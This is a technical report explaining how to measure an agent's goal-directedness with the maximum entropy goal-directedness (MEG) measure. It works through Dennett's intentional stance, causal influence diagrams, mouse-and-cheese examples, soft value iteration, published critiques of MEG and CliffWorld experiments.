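# Measuring the Goal-Directedness of Agents and the Assumption That Other Agents Can Be Left Out

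## Goals, utility functions and causal models

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour is aimed at a goal. People clearly pursue goals and rolling stones clearly don't, but clams, thermostats, chess programs and software agents that book flights fall somewhere in between. Philosophers care where these cases fall because pursuing goals is a large part of what it means to be an agent. Engineers care because many worries about harm from AI concern systems that pursue goals, which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give as a reason for measuring goal-directedness. They consider when it helps to say that a system has a goal, and how much it helps, rather than whether the system really has one.

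### The intentional stance

"Helps" here means "helps to predict", a reading that comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) considered someone who is playing chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could work out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature (the physical stance), which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The player could instead follow the program step by step, assuming that the machine works as designed (the design stance), but the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for that, even for their programmers. The player's best hope was to work out the most rational move, given the rules and the aim of winning, and expect the computer to make it. This is the intentional stance. It means treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought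 to believe and want, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett also applied this stance to a mouse. If the mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we can predict which way it will go without running maze experiments.

In 1971 Dennett called the choice of stance pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) adds that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but whether it succeeds once we do is an objective fact. This answers the objection that talk of goals may only reflect our ignorance, since a being that could compute the motion of every particle would have no use for the stance. Martians with perfect knowledge of physics could predict every finger movement a stockbroker makes on the telephone to order 500 shares. But they would miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless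 other finger movements would have placed the same order.

The harder problem is that the intentional stance seems to fit everything. Dennett's example was a lectern, which we could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting above all to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett answered that we gain no predictive power from it, because we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to match.

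*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) describes a mathematical form of the same problem, citing a classical result about inferring goals from behaviour. A reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. A system that is indifferent between all outcomes might do anything, so nothing it does can count against the hypothesis that it has this reward function. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) likewise notes that modelling something as an agent with a constant utility function yields no false predictions but no informative ones either.

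So a goal must narrow down what the system will do next, not just fit its behaviour, and goals can do this to different degrees. Dennett estimated that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical chess position have any merit. Assuming that the opponent wants to win therefore rules out most moves, but doesn't identify the one they will play. Dennett offered no scale for this partial success. Building one requires a precise statement of what a goal predicts and a way to score the prediction.

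### One mouse, two directions

MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse, in a simpler setting. The mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, and a block of cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, moves left or right, and either gets the cheese or doesn't.

A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation the agent can observe. This mouse can observe two situations (cheese left, cheese right) and can go left or right in each. One policy is to move towards the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side it is on. Another is to go left every time. A policy describes only behaviour, so two mice with different internal workings can have the same policy.

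A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. Say +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not. In this setting the utility function is a hypothesis that an observer puts forward about what the mouse pursues, and the mouse need not represent it anywhere in its brain. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable the policy makes each outcome. For the mouse that goes the right way 80% of the time it is

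0.8 × (+1) + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6.

A mouse that always goes left finds the cheese half the time, so its expected utility is 0. Always moving towards the cheese gives an expected utility of 1, the highest possible here, so that policy is optimal.

The usual justification for describing a goal with a single number per outcome is a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which Levine (2026) presents for mathematicians in *Math for AI Safety*. The theorem concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It assumes that the agent can compare any two lotteries, that its preferences are never circular, that tiny changes in probability never abruptly reverse them, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change their order. Such an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. The theorem fixes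 that function only up to scale and starting point. Assigning a mouse 10 for cheese and 0 for none describes the same preferences as assigning it +1 and −1, so a sensible measure of goal-directedness should give the same value for both.

### Drawing the mouse as a causal model

Expected utility depends on the effects of the mouse's moves, which a causal Bayesian network can represent. The network consists of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. The mouse example needs three variables: S for the position of the cheese, D for the move, and T for the outcome. An arrow runs from S to D because the mouse sees the cheese before moving. Arrows run from both S and D to T because the outcome depends on where the cheese is and where the mouse goes.

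Each variable also carries a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it, and multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete course of events:

P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D).

For the mouse that goes to the correct side 80% of the time, the probability that the cheese is on the left, the mouse goes left and the mouse eats the cheese is 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4.

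The network is causal because it can also be used to predict the effects of interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, replacing that variable's usual mechanism and leaving all the others unchanged. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) identifies this concern with intervention, rather than observation alone, as the key difference between causal models and models of association. For example, if we only learn that the mouse went left, the cheese was probably on the left, since the mouse usually moves towards it, and the probability that the mouse ate is 0.8. If we instead place the mouse on the left ourselves, regardless of where the cheese is, the probability is 0.5.

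Interventions also help to tell goals apart. If a mouse goes left every day in a grid where the cheese is always on the left, it might be after the cheese or might just like the left. The two hypotheses predict different behaviour if the cheese is moved. Levine applies the test to a thermostat. If its output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it cools the room it used to warm, and calls for more cooling the further the temperature drops. "It wants the room at 20 degrees" was a good predictor only under the original wiring. In practice an observer can seldom run every such test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists the conditions under which behavioural experiments could identify an agent's goal even in principle. The observer would need full observability and the freedom to design the agent's environments,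 and the agent would have to maximise its utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new settings. The paper judges these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

So far the mouse's move is a variable like any other, with a fixed table of probabilities. A causal influence diagram keeps the same graph but divides the variables into decisions, chance events and utilities. In the mouse's diagram, D becomes a decision, S stays a chance event, and the outcome T supplies the utility. D no longer has a probability table, because the diagram leaves open how the agent will choose. Specifying a policy fills in that table and turns the diagram back into an ordinary causal network, from which one can calculate an expected utility. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. Without the arrow from S to D, the mouse has to move without knowing S, and no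 policy has an expected utility above 0.

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave after training on some objective. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), notes in a footnote that a causal graph can represent Dennett's physical stance and an influence diagram his intentional stance. For the mouse, the causal graph records that it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The influence diagram contains a hypothesis about why, and one can ask how well that hypothesis would have predicted the 80%.

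Most agents of interest make more than one decision. The standard model for them is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent sees the state of the world and picks an action, and the next state depends on the current state, the action and chance. Each state has a utility, and the agent's total utility is the sum over all steps. "Markov" means that earlier history makes no further difference once the current state is known. If the agent gets only partial information about the state, the process is partially observable. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that doesn't know its own position or the cheese's, but can smell at each of two steps which direction the cheese is in. In both versions, the probabilities that govern the next state are a fixed part of the environment and stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts.

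### Scoring a prediction

Suppose an observer forecasts the mouse's next move by giving each direction a probability. A common way to score the forecast is to take the logarithm of the probability it gave to the move the mouse actually made. The score is 0 if that probability was 1 and negative otherwise. An observer who treats the move as a fair coin flip gives each direction probability one half and scores ln(0.5) = −0.69 nats, whichever way the mouse goes. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, pointed out that the base of the logarithm only sets the unit of information, with base 2 giving bits and base e giving what he called natural units, or nats. One fair coin flip is therefore 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. Many statisticians equivalently flip the sign and treat the score as a penalty, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) do in their review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation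 and forecast evaluation*.

The logarithmic score has the property that forecasters do best, on average, by stating the true probabilities. (The technical term is "strictly proper".) Take the 80% mouse again. A forecast of 0.8 for "towards the cheese" scores on average

0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2) = −0.50,

which beats the coin's −0.69. An overconfident forecast of 0.99 averages −0.93, worse than the coin. A forecast of complete certainty scores minus infinity the first time the mouse turns the wrong way. This matters for goals, because "the mouse wants cheese and is perfectly rational" is a forecast of complete certainty. Dennett's advice was to start from perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances dictate. A numerical score forces the same revision, so a useful hypothesis about a goal has to include some allowance for how competently the agent pursues it.

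Entropy measures how unpredictable a policy is to someone who already knows it. For the mouse it is the average score of the correct forecast with the minus sign removed, so the 80% policy has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Entropy and expected utility are separate properties:

| Policy | Expected utility | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese with probability 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
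| Left or right by a fair coin | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always left | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | −1 | 0 |

The coin-flipping mouse and the mouse that always goes left both have an expected utility of 0, although the first is as random as possible and the second is completely predictable. An observer who knew only that a mouse's expected utility is 0 would have no reason to predict left over right. The cautious prediction is the most random policy with that expected utility, called the maximum entropy policy.

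MacDermott and colleagues build their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from forecasts of this kind, and count how many nats the forecasts gain over a uniform guess. The uniform guess is a fairly weak baseline because it would give the lectern a decent chance of moving. Beating it is therefore easier than passing Dennett's test, which was to improve on what we already knew.

### More than one mouse

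All of this describes one deciding agent. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that influence diagrams began as a formalism for a single agent in an environment that otherwise varies at random, while real agents deal with people and other machines. They add a second mouse to the example. Both mice smell the cheese and move at the same moment, and in the competitive version each wants to get there first. How well a mouse does now depends on both mice's moves, and its best policy may depend on what it expects the other to do.

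Leaving the second mouse out involves two assumptions, which this report calls outcome independence and policy independence. Outcome independence is the assumption that other agents' decisions do not affect this agent's utility. Policy independence is the assumption that other agents' policies stay the same when this agent's policy changes. A rival that runs left every morning out of habit and eats whatever it finds there violates only outcome independence. It takes some cheese from the first mouse, but it will keep running left whatever the first mouse does. A rival that watches where the first mouse tends to go, and changes its own habits to get there sooner, violates both assumptions.

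## Scoring behaviour against a known goal

MEG is the number of nats an observer gains by predicting an agent's behaviour from a utility function instead of guessing at random. The earlier example of a single mouse shows how MacDermott and colleagues calculate it. The mouse's utility is +1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time.

### The most random way to do this well

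To allow for clumsy agents, MacDermott and colleagues consider every expected utility a policy can attain, which for the mouse is every value from −1 to 1. For each value, they take the maximum entropy policy, which is the most random policy that attains it.

Many policies have the same expected utility. If the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability a when the cheese is on the left and b when it is on the right, its expected utility is a + b − 1, so any a and b that add up to 1.6 give an expected utility of 0.6. A mouse that always succeeds on the left but only 60% of the time on the right has a policy with an entropy of 0.34 nats. A mouse that succeeds 80% of the time on both sides has a policy with an entropy of 0.50 nats, the highest possible for this expected utility. Wanting cheese doesn't explain why a mouse would be better on the left, so an observer who knows only the goal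 and the expected utility should forecast 80% on both sides.

This applies the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed in 1957. When several probability distributions fit the known facts, the principle is to choose the most random one, since any other choice adds an assumption the facts don't support.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, also justified the maximum entropy policy by proving that it has the best worst-case log score of any forecast based only on the known constraints (here, that the expected utility is 0.6). Suppose an observer forecasts a = 1 and b = 0.6, but the mouse actually has a = 0.6 and b = 1. The observer scores minus infinity, because the forecast gave zero probability to moves that this mouse often makes. The even forecast of 80% averages −0.50 against either mouse.

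When the agent makes a single decision, its maximum entropy policies all have the form

P(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]).

Here s is what the agent observes, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of taking action d after observing s, the sum runs over all actions d′, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. As β rises, it favours better actions more strongly, and in the limit of infinite β it always takes the best one. When β is negative, it favours worse actions. For the mouse, the probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which is 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8 when β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

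### The best forecast and its score

Each value of β gives one forecast. The observer tries them all on the mouse's actual policy and keeps the one with the best average log score. For the 80% mouse, some of the results are:

| Forecast probability of moving towards the cheese | β | Average log score | Gain over uniform guessing (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
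| 0.8 | 0.69 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | −0.54 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | −0.93 | −0.24 |

The best forecast has a success probability of 0.8, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. (MacDermott and colleagues label this forecast "0.8", but its expected utility is 0.6.) For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, the forecast is certain and correct, and MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

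In general, for an observed policy π and a utility function U,

MEG(π, U) = max over q of E_π [ Σ ( ln q(D | Pa_D) − ln(1/n_D) ) ].

The maximum is over all maximum entropy policies q for U, and the sum is over the agent's decisions D. Pa_D is what the agent observes before decision D, and n_D is the number of actions available to it there. E_π is the average over what happens when the agent follows its actual policy π.

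MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. Each move by the 80% mouse adds 0.19 nats of evidence on average. After 20 moves the total is about 3.9 nats, so the observed moves are typically about 47 times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under coin flipping.

When an observer has only a record of the agent's moves, not its policy, MacDermott and colleagues replace E_π with an average over the record and describe the result as an unbiased estimate of MEG. The average is unbiased for a forecast fixed in advance, but not when the observer has used the same record to choose the best β. After one recorded move, a β of plus or minus infinity fits perfectly, so even a coin-flipping mouse appears to score 0.69 nats. The error shrinks quickly with more data. For this mouse, the estimate is too high on average by roughly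 1/(2n) nats after n moves, or 0.005 nats after 100.

MEG does not measure how predictable an agent is. The mouse that always goes left is fully predictable, but its expected utility is 0, so its MEG is also 0. The lopsided mouse with a = 1 and b = 0.6 has the same MEG as the even 80% mouse, although someone who knew both mice's habits could predict the lopsided one better.

In fact, when the utility function is known, MEG depends on a policy only through its expected utility. This follows from a formula in a tutorial by Gleave and Toyer (2022), *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the mouse, a policy with expected utility u gives the forecast with parameter β an average log score of

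β × u − ln(e^β + e^−β).

With β = ln 2 and u = 0.6, this is 0.42 − 0.92 = −0.50, as before. The formula depends on the policy only through u. The best β is the one whose forecast also has expected utility u. MEG then equals the entropy of uniform guessing minus the entropy of that forecast (0.69 − 0.50 for the 80% mouse). It is the smallest reduction in randomness, relative to uniform guessing, needed to match the agent's expected utility.

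### Rescaling, reversal and lack of influence

Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change MEG. If we replace U with a × U + b, where a is not zero, two policies have equal expected utility under the new function exactly when they do under U. The most random policies at each level of expected utility are therefore the same as before. Since these policies are the forecasts, the best score is also the same. For example, assigning the mouse a utility of 10 for cheese and 0 for none still gives an MEG of 0.19.

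This proof also works when a is negative, so U and −U give every policy the same score. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting cheese, as much as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that MEG measures how unlikely it is that an agent's performance is an accident, and always missing the cheese is as unlikely as always getting it. But they accept that one might prefer to call such a mouse negatively goal-directed, and suggest multiplying MEG by the sign of

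(expected utility of the agent's policy) − (expected utility of the uniform policy).

A signed version would give the cheese-avoiding mouse −0.69, and a mouse that goes the right way only 20% of the time −0.19. The paper uses the unsigned version for simplicity. An observer needs the sign to know what an agent is trying to achieve, and not only whether its behaviour is related to cheese.

MEG is never negative, because uniform guessing is always one of the maximum entropy policies and gains exactly 0 over itself. An agent that chooses uniformly at random has an MEG of 0, because no forecast predicts it better than uniform guessing. MEG also can't exceed the sum of ln(n_D) over all decisions, because the log of a probability is at most 0. This upper limit is 0.69 for one choice between two moves and 6.9 for ten such choices, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

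An agent reaches the upper bound if it follows the only optimal policy, or the only worst one. When several policies are optimal, an agent that follows one of them scores lower, because succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. Suppose a mouse chooses between four doors and can see cheese behind two of them. The most random optimal policy picks each of these two doors half the time, so any mouse that always finds cheese scores ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69, half the maximum of 1.39.

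Finally, MEG is 0 if nothing the agent decides can affect the utility. MacDermott and colleagues express this condition as a causal graph in which no path of arrows leads from a decision to the variables that determine the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random policy with that utility is the uniform one. The only available forecast is therefore uniform guessing, which is also the baseline, so the forecast can't improve on it. For example, a mouse scores 0 for the goal of making it rain, however regular its habits are, because nothing it does affects the weather.

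### Ziebart's method and the problem of scale

MacDermott and colleagues adapted their forecasts from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's utility function from its behaviour. Ziebart and colleagues describe each course of events by a list of features and assume that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of them. In one experiment, the agent was a simulated mechanic who tested and replaced car parts, and the features were the cost to the owner, the mechanic's profit and the time taken.

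The method looks for a model policy with the same expected total of each feature as the observed behaviour. Such a policy does exactly as well as the observed agent under any feature weights, so the observer doesn't need to know the true ones. Usually no optimal policy matches the totals, but many partly random policies do. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest causal entropy, and the calculation also gives the weights, which are the multipliers that enforce the matching. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same principle to select the least biased of the many explanations that fit an expert's behaviour.

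Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it takes them. As Gleave and Toyer explain, the entropy of the whole course of events would also include randomness in the environment, and maximising it would favour actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. For example, a mouse might choose between a safe path worth 2 and a jump worth 5 if it succeeds (one time in ten) and −5 if it fails. The jump's expected utility is −4. With β = 1, the causal method predicts that the mouse will jump about 0.2% of the time. An older method, which weights each complete course of events by its probability times the exponential of its utility, predicts a jump 67% of the time. Ziebart and colleagues describe the older method's mistake as letting the agent choose the outcomes of chance events, subject to a penalty.

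In the mechanic experiment, Ziebart and colleagues compared their method with a model that predicted each action from how often the mechanic had taken it before. Their method predicted better even with a tenth of the training data. This baseline is harder to beat than MEG's uniform guess. However, the simulated mechanic was maximising a weighted sum of these features, with some noise, so the experiment shows how useful a goal is for prediction when the agent has a goal of the assumed kind.

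An observer who already has a utility function in mind can insert it into Ziebart's formula in place of the weighted sum, but the score then depends on the scale of the utility function, because this amounts to fixing β at 1. With payoffs of +1 and −1, the forecast probability of a move towards the cheese is 0.88. With payoffs of +2 and −2, which describe the same preferences, it is 0.98. Researchers often insert complicated utility functions in this way, and Gleave and Toyer report that it seems to work well in practice, although the original justification in terms of matching features no longer applies.

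MacDermott and colleagues report that, for a mouse that always reaches the cheese, doubling the payoffs improves the average log score from −0.13 to −0.018. The mouse would seem more goal-directed just because the observer chose bigger numbers. For a mouse that reaches the cheese 80% of the time, doubling the payoffs lowers the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than the score for a coin-flip prediction.

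MEG avoids this by treating the whole utility function, whatever its form, as the only feature and β as its weight. If the payoffs double, the best β halves and the forecast stays the same.

### Agents that make several decisions

An agent that makes several decisions has to consider what it will do later. Suppose a mouse starts at a fork. One way leads to a junction, where turning left gets it cheese and turning right gets it nothing. The other way leads to an empty room, where it can also turn left or right but finds nothing. Cheese is worth 1 and everything else 0. What is the most random policy that gets the cheese half the time?

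For Markov decision processes, MacDermott and colleagues find such policies by soft value iteration, a procedure from Ziebart's work. It starts at the last decision and works backwards, giving each action a value Q. At the last decision n, this is the expected utility of the action:

Q_n(d | s) = E[U_n | d, s].

At each earlier decision t, it is the expected utility of that step plus a "soft" value for the state s′ that comes next:

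Q_t(d | s) = E[ U_t + (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × Q_{t+1}(d′ | s′)) | d, s ].

At every decision, the maximum entropy policy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × Q). Replacing the soft value with the value of the best next action would give ordinary value iteration, the standard way to compute an optimal policy. The two methods agree when β is infinite.

For the mouse at the fork, take β = ln 3. At the junction, exp(β × Q) is 3 for turning towards the cheese and 1 for turning away, so a mouse that reaches the junction gets the cheese with probability 3/4. The soft value of the junction is ln(3 + 1) / ln 3 = 1.26. In the empty room both turns have exp(β × Q) = 1, and the soft value is ln(1 + 1) / ln 3 = 0.63. At the fork, exp(β × Q) is therefore 4 for the junction and 2 for the empty room, so the mouse chooses the junction with probability 2/3. Its overall probability of getting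 the cheese is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, as required.

The empty room has a positive soft value because the mouse can still behave randomly there, and the procedure rewards randomness. The junction's soft value is only 0.63 higher, less than the full value of the cheese, because a mouse with this β will sometimes take the wrong turn there. If the mouse expected to choose perfectly at the junction but chose at the fork with the same β, it would pick the junction 3/4 of the time.

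The resulting policy follows the route to the cheese with probability 1/2 and each of the three other routes with probability 1/6. Its entropy is 1.24 nats, compared with 1.39 for uniform guessing. Any mouse that gets the cheese half the time in this maze therefore has an MEG of 0.14.

We chose β = ln 3 here to give round numbers, but normally an observer has to search for the best β. The average log score has a single peak as β varies, and its slope has a simple form:

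(expected utility of the observed policy) − (expected utility of the forecast).

If the observed agent does better than the forecast, the algorithm raises β, and if it does worse, the algorithm lowers β. For the original 80% mouse, the algorithm can start from β = 0, where the forecast has an expected utility of 0. The mouse's expected utility is 0.6, so a step equal to the difference takes β to 0.6. The forecast now has an expected utility of 0.54, and the next step takes β to 0.66, then 0.68, and so on towards ln 2 = 0.69. With several decisions, the algorithm runs soft value iteration again after each step. If the observed policy is optimal, β increases forever, but the score settles quickly. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the score is within 0.003 of its limit by the time β reaches 3.

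To compute the slope, the observer needs to know how well the forecast policy would do, and can't learn this from recordings of the agent alone. MacDermott and colleagues therefore require the observer to be able to run different policies in the agent's environment. Gleave and Toyer's derivation also requires that the observed agent acted in the same environment as the forecast policy, with the same probabilities of moving from state to state. MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithm in a small gridworld called CliffWorld, where MEG fell towards 0 as they made the agent's moves more random.

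### No cheese, a black hole and a stone

Rajcic and Søgaard object that MEG confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. They give three examples and regard the problems these raise as technical and easy to fix.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's first example, the mouse is in a grid without any cheese. Every policy is then optimal and random wandering looks the same as pursuing cheese, so they conclude that by this definition any agent is goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. But MEG doesn't give every optimal policy a high score. In the empty grid every policy has an expected utility of −1, so the only forecast is uniform guessing and every mouse scores 0. They anticipate this reply in a footnote, where they point out that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid, so all behaviours are "equally goal-directed toward the cheese". The scores are equal,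 but a score of 0 means there is no evidence of a goal.

A better objection is that a mouse can search for cheese that isn't there, as people search the house for keys they left at work. Suppose one side of the grid always smells of cheese, and the mouse follows the smell 80% of the time. If there is cheese at the source of the smell on one day in a thousand, and the mouse can't tell which day, its MEG is 0.19. The average payoff from following the smell is tiny, but a large β compensates, as it does for any change of scale. If there is never any cheese, its MEG is 0. The mouse behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference in score depends on an event that may never have happened while anyone was watching. MEG uses the real chances of finding cheese, whereas Dennett's intentional stance would use the mouse's beliefs about them.

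Another example replaces the cheese with a black hole, which the mouse falls into whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt whether the zero-score result covers this case, because one could model the mouse's choices as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility. They are right about the wording of the result. If the graph distinguishes falling in from the left from falling in from the right, there is an arrow from the decision to the outcome, and the condition of no causal path fails. But the proof still works because it only requires every policy to have the same expected utility, so the mouse scores 0 however we draw the graph. An observer could get a positive score by supposing that the mouse prefers to fall in from the left, but that is a different goal, and the mouse can affect whether it is met.

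The remaining example is a stone that craves cheese but can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the zero-score result may already deal with it, and offer it mainly as a step towards the black hole. Yet it is a harder case for MEG than the other two. If the model gives the stone only one possible action, staying put, uniform guessing predicts it perfectly and its MEG is 0. Its MEG is also 0 if it can "try" to go left or right without any effect. But if the observer reuses the mouse's diagram, the stone has three possible moves: left, right and stay. It always stays and never gets the cheese, so it has the lowest possible expected utility, −1. The most random policy with that expected utility stays half the time and moves away from the cheese half the time. This policy predicts the stone with a log score of −0.69, against −1.10 for a uniform guess over three moves. The stone's MEG is therefore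 0.41, or −0.41 with the sign correction, as if it were mildly averse to cheese. For the goal of staying where it is, the stone scores 1.10, the maximum.

Like Dennett's lectern, the stone beats the uniform guess only because that guess gives it a good chance of moving (here two-thirds). The zero-score result doesn't help, since in this model a moving stone would reach the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues do warn that MEG depends on the choice of variables, including how finely the model divides decisions. To avoid the problem, the observer must list only actions the agent can really take, and so must know something about its abilities before measuring its goals.

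An agent's MEG also depends on what the diagram assumes it can perceive. For example, a mouse might always go where it smells cheese, though the smell indicates the correct side only 80% of the time. If the diagram assumes that the mouse knows where the cheese is, its MEG is 0.19. If the diagram includes the unreliable smell and lets the mouse observe only that, following the smell is the unique optimal policy and the mouse's MEG is 0.69. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* raises the same concern about behavioural measures in general, since an agent may keep failing because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting scores for an agent's capabilities could help. With MEG, the adjustment has to be made in the diagram, so an observer who wrongly assumes that the mouse knows where the cheese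 is will underestimate how goal-directed it is.

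## Scoring behaviour when the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that seems to be trying to influence its users' preferences, though nobody has a clear idea in which direction. For such cases they compute MEG for every utility function in some class and keep the highest score:

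MEG(π, class) = max over U in the class of MEG(π, U).

The observer can define the class of utility functions by choosing target variables, the things the agent might care about, and including every utility function of them. Rescaling a function makes no difference, so if the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three functions to try, in which the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent. Indifference scores 0 and the two preferences score the same, so the 80% mouse still scores 0.19.

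### Searching with a neural network

Most targets allow too many utility functions to try one by one. For Markov decision processes, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network's parameters together with β. At each step, they run soft value iteration to get a forecast policy. Roughly speaking, the adjustment then raises the utility of states that the agent visits more often than the forecast policy does, and lowers the utility of states that the agent visits less often.

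This search gives only a lower bound. Any utility function it finds belongs to the class, so the best score in the class is at least as high as the one found. But gradient ascent climbs to a nearby peak, and with a neural network there may be a higher peak elsewhere. A high result is therefore evidence of a goal, while a low result may only mean that the search went badly. (The problem disappears when the utility function is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in Ziebart's method, because the score then has a single peak.)

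An observer who has only a record of the agent's moves can also overestimate its goal-directedness. Fitting β to the record inflates the score a little, and each additional parameter inflates it by about the same amount, provided that there are many more moves than parameters. With a short record and a large network, even random moves can appear goal-directed. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm avoids this error by taking the agent's policy as input instead of a record of its moves.

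### Goals on the way to other goals

Agents often pursue one thing to get another, and an observer may see only the earlier part. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if some intermediate variables M screen off a target T from an agent's decisions, then the agent's MEG with respect to M is at least as high as its MEG with respect to T. M screens off T when, once we know M, the decisions carry no further information about T.

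The proof turns any utility function of T into an equivalent one of M. Suppose a mouse that eats cheese today has a 90% chance of being healthy next week, and a mouse that goes without has a 50% chance. An observer who thinks the mouse wants to be healthy gives health a utility of 1 and illness 0. The observer could instead give cheese a utility of 0.9 and no cheese 0.5. Every policy has the same expected utility either way, so the forecasts and the scores are also the same. The general recipe is

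U_M(m) = Σ P(T = t | M = m) × U_T(t),

where the sum is over the values of T. It works because of the screening off, which ensures that P(T = t | M = m) doesn't depend on the agent's policy. Every score available for T is then available for M too.

Using M as the target may also give a higher score. Suppose a mouse chooses between four doors. The first and second each lead to a piece of cheese, the third leads to bread, and the fourth leads to nothing. All three foods are equally filling, and the mouse always chooses the first door. If the target is whether the mouse ends up full, three of the four doors are optimal, and the mouse scores ln 4 − ln 3 = 0.29. If the target is what the mouse eats, the observer can hypothesise that it wants that particular piece of cheese. Only the first door is then optimal, and the mouse scores ln 4 = 1.39.

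MacDermott and colleagues conclude that we don't have to look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goals, since an agent that is goal-directed with respect to next week must be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow. But this means we can't tell from MEG whether the agent wants the intermediate goal for its own sake. They call such goals "pseudo-terminal".

The theorem fails without screening off. For example, a light points up or down at random, and cheese drops if a mouse pushes a lever the same way. A mouse that always matches the light scores 0.69 for getting cheese. Its score for the position of the lever is 0, because it pushes the lever up half the time, as a mouse choosing at random would. The lever's position doesn't screen off the cheese, since whether cheese drops also depends on the light. If the observer includes both the light and the lever in the target, the score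 is 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that follow instructions, whose goal-directedness is fully measured only if the target includes the instruction.

### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. The known-utility score uses this reward. For the unknown-utility score, the researchers used a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units to search over utility functions of the agent's position, and averaged several runs from different random starting parameters.

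In one experiment, the agent moved at random with probability ε and otherwise followed an optimal policy.

| ε | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards 0, but at ε = 0.1 the unknown-utility score is more than ten times the known-utility score. Some gap is expected, since a search over many functions should do at least as well as one, but this gap is very large.

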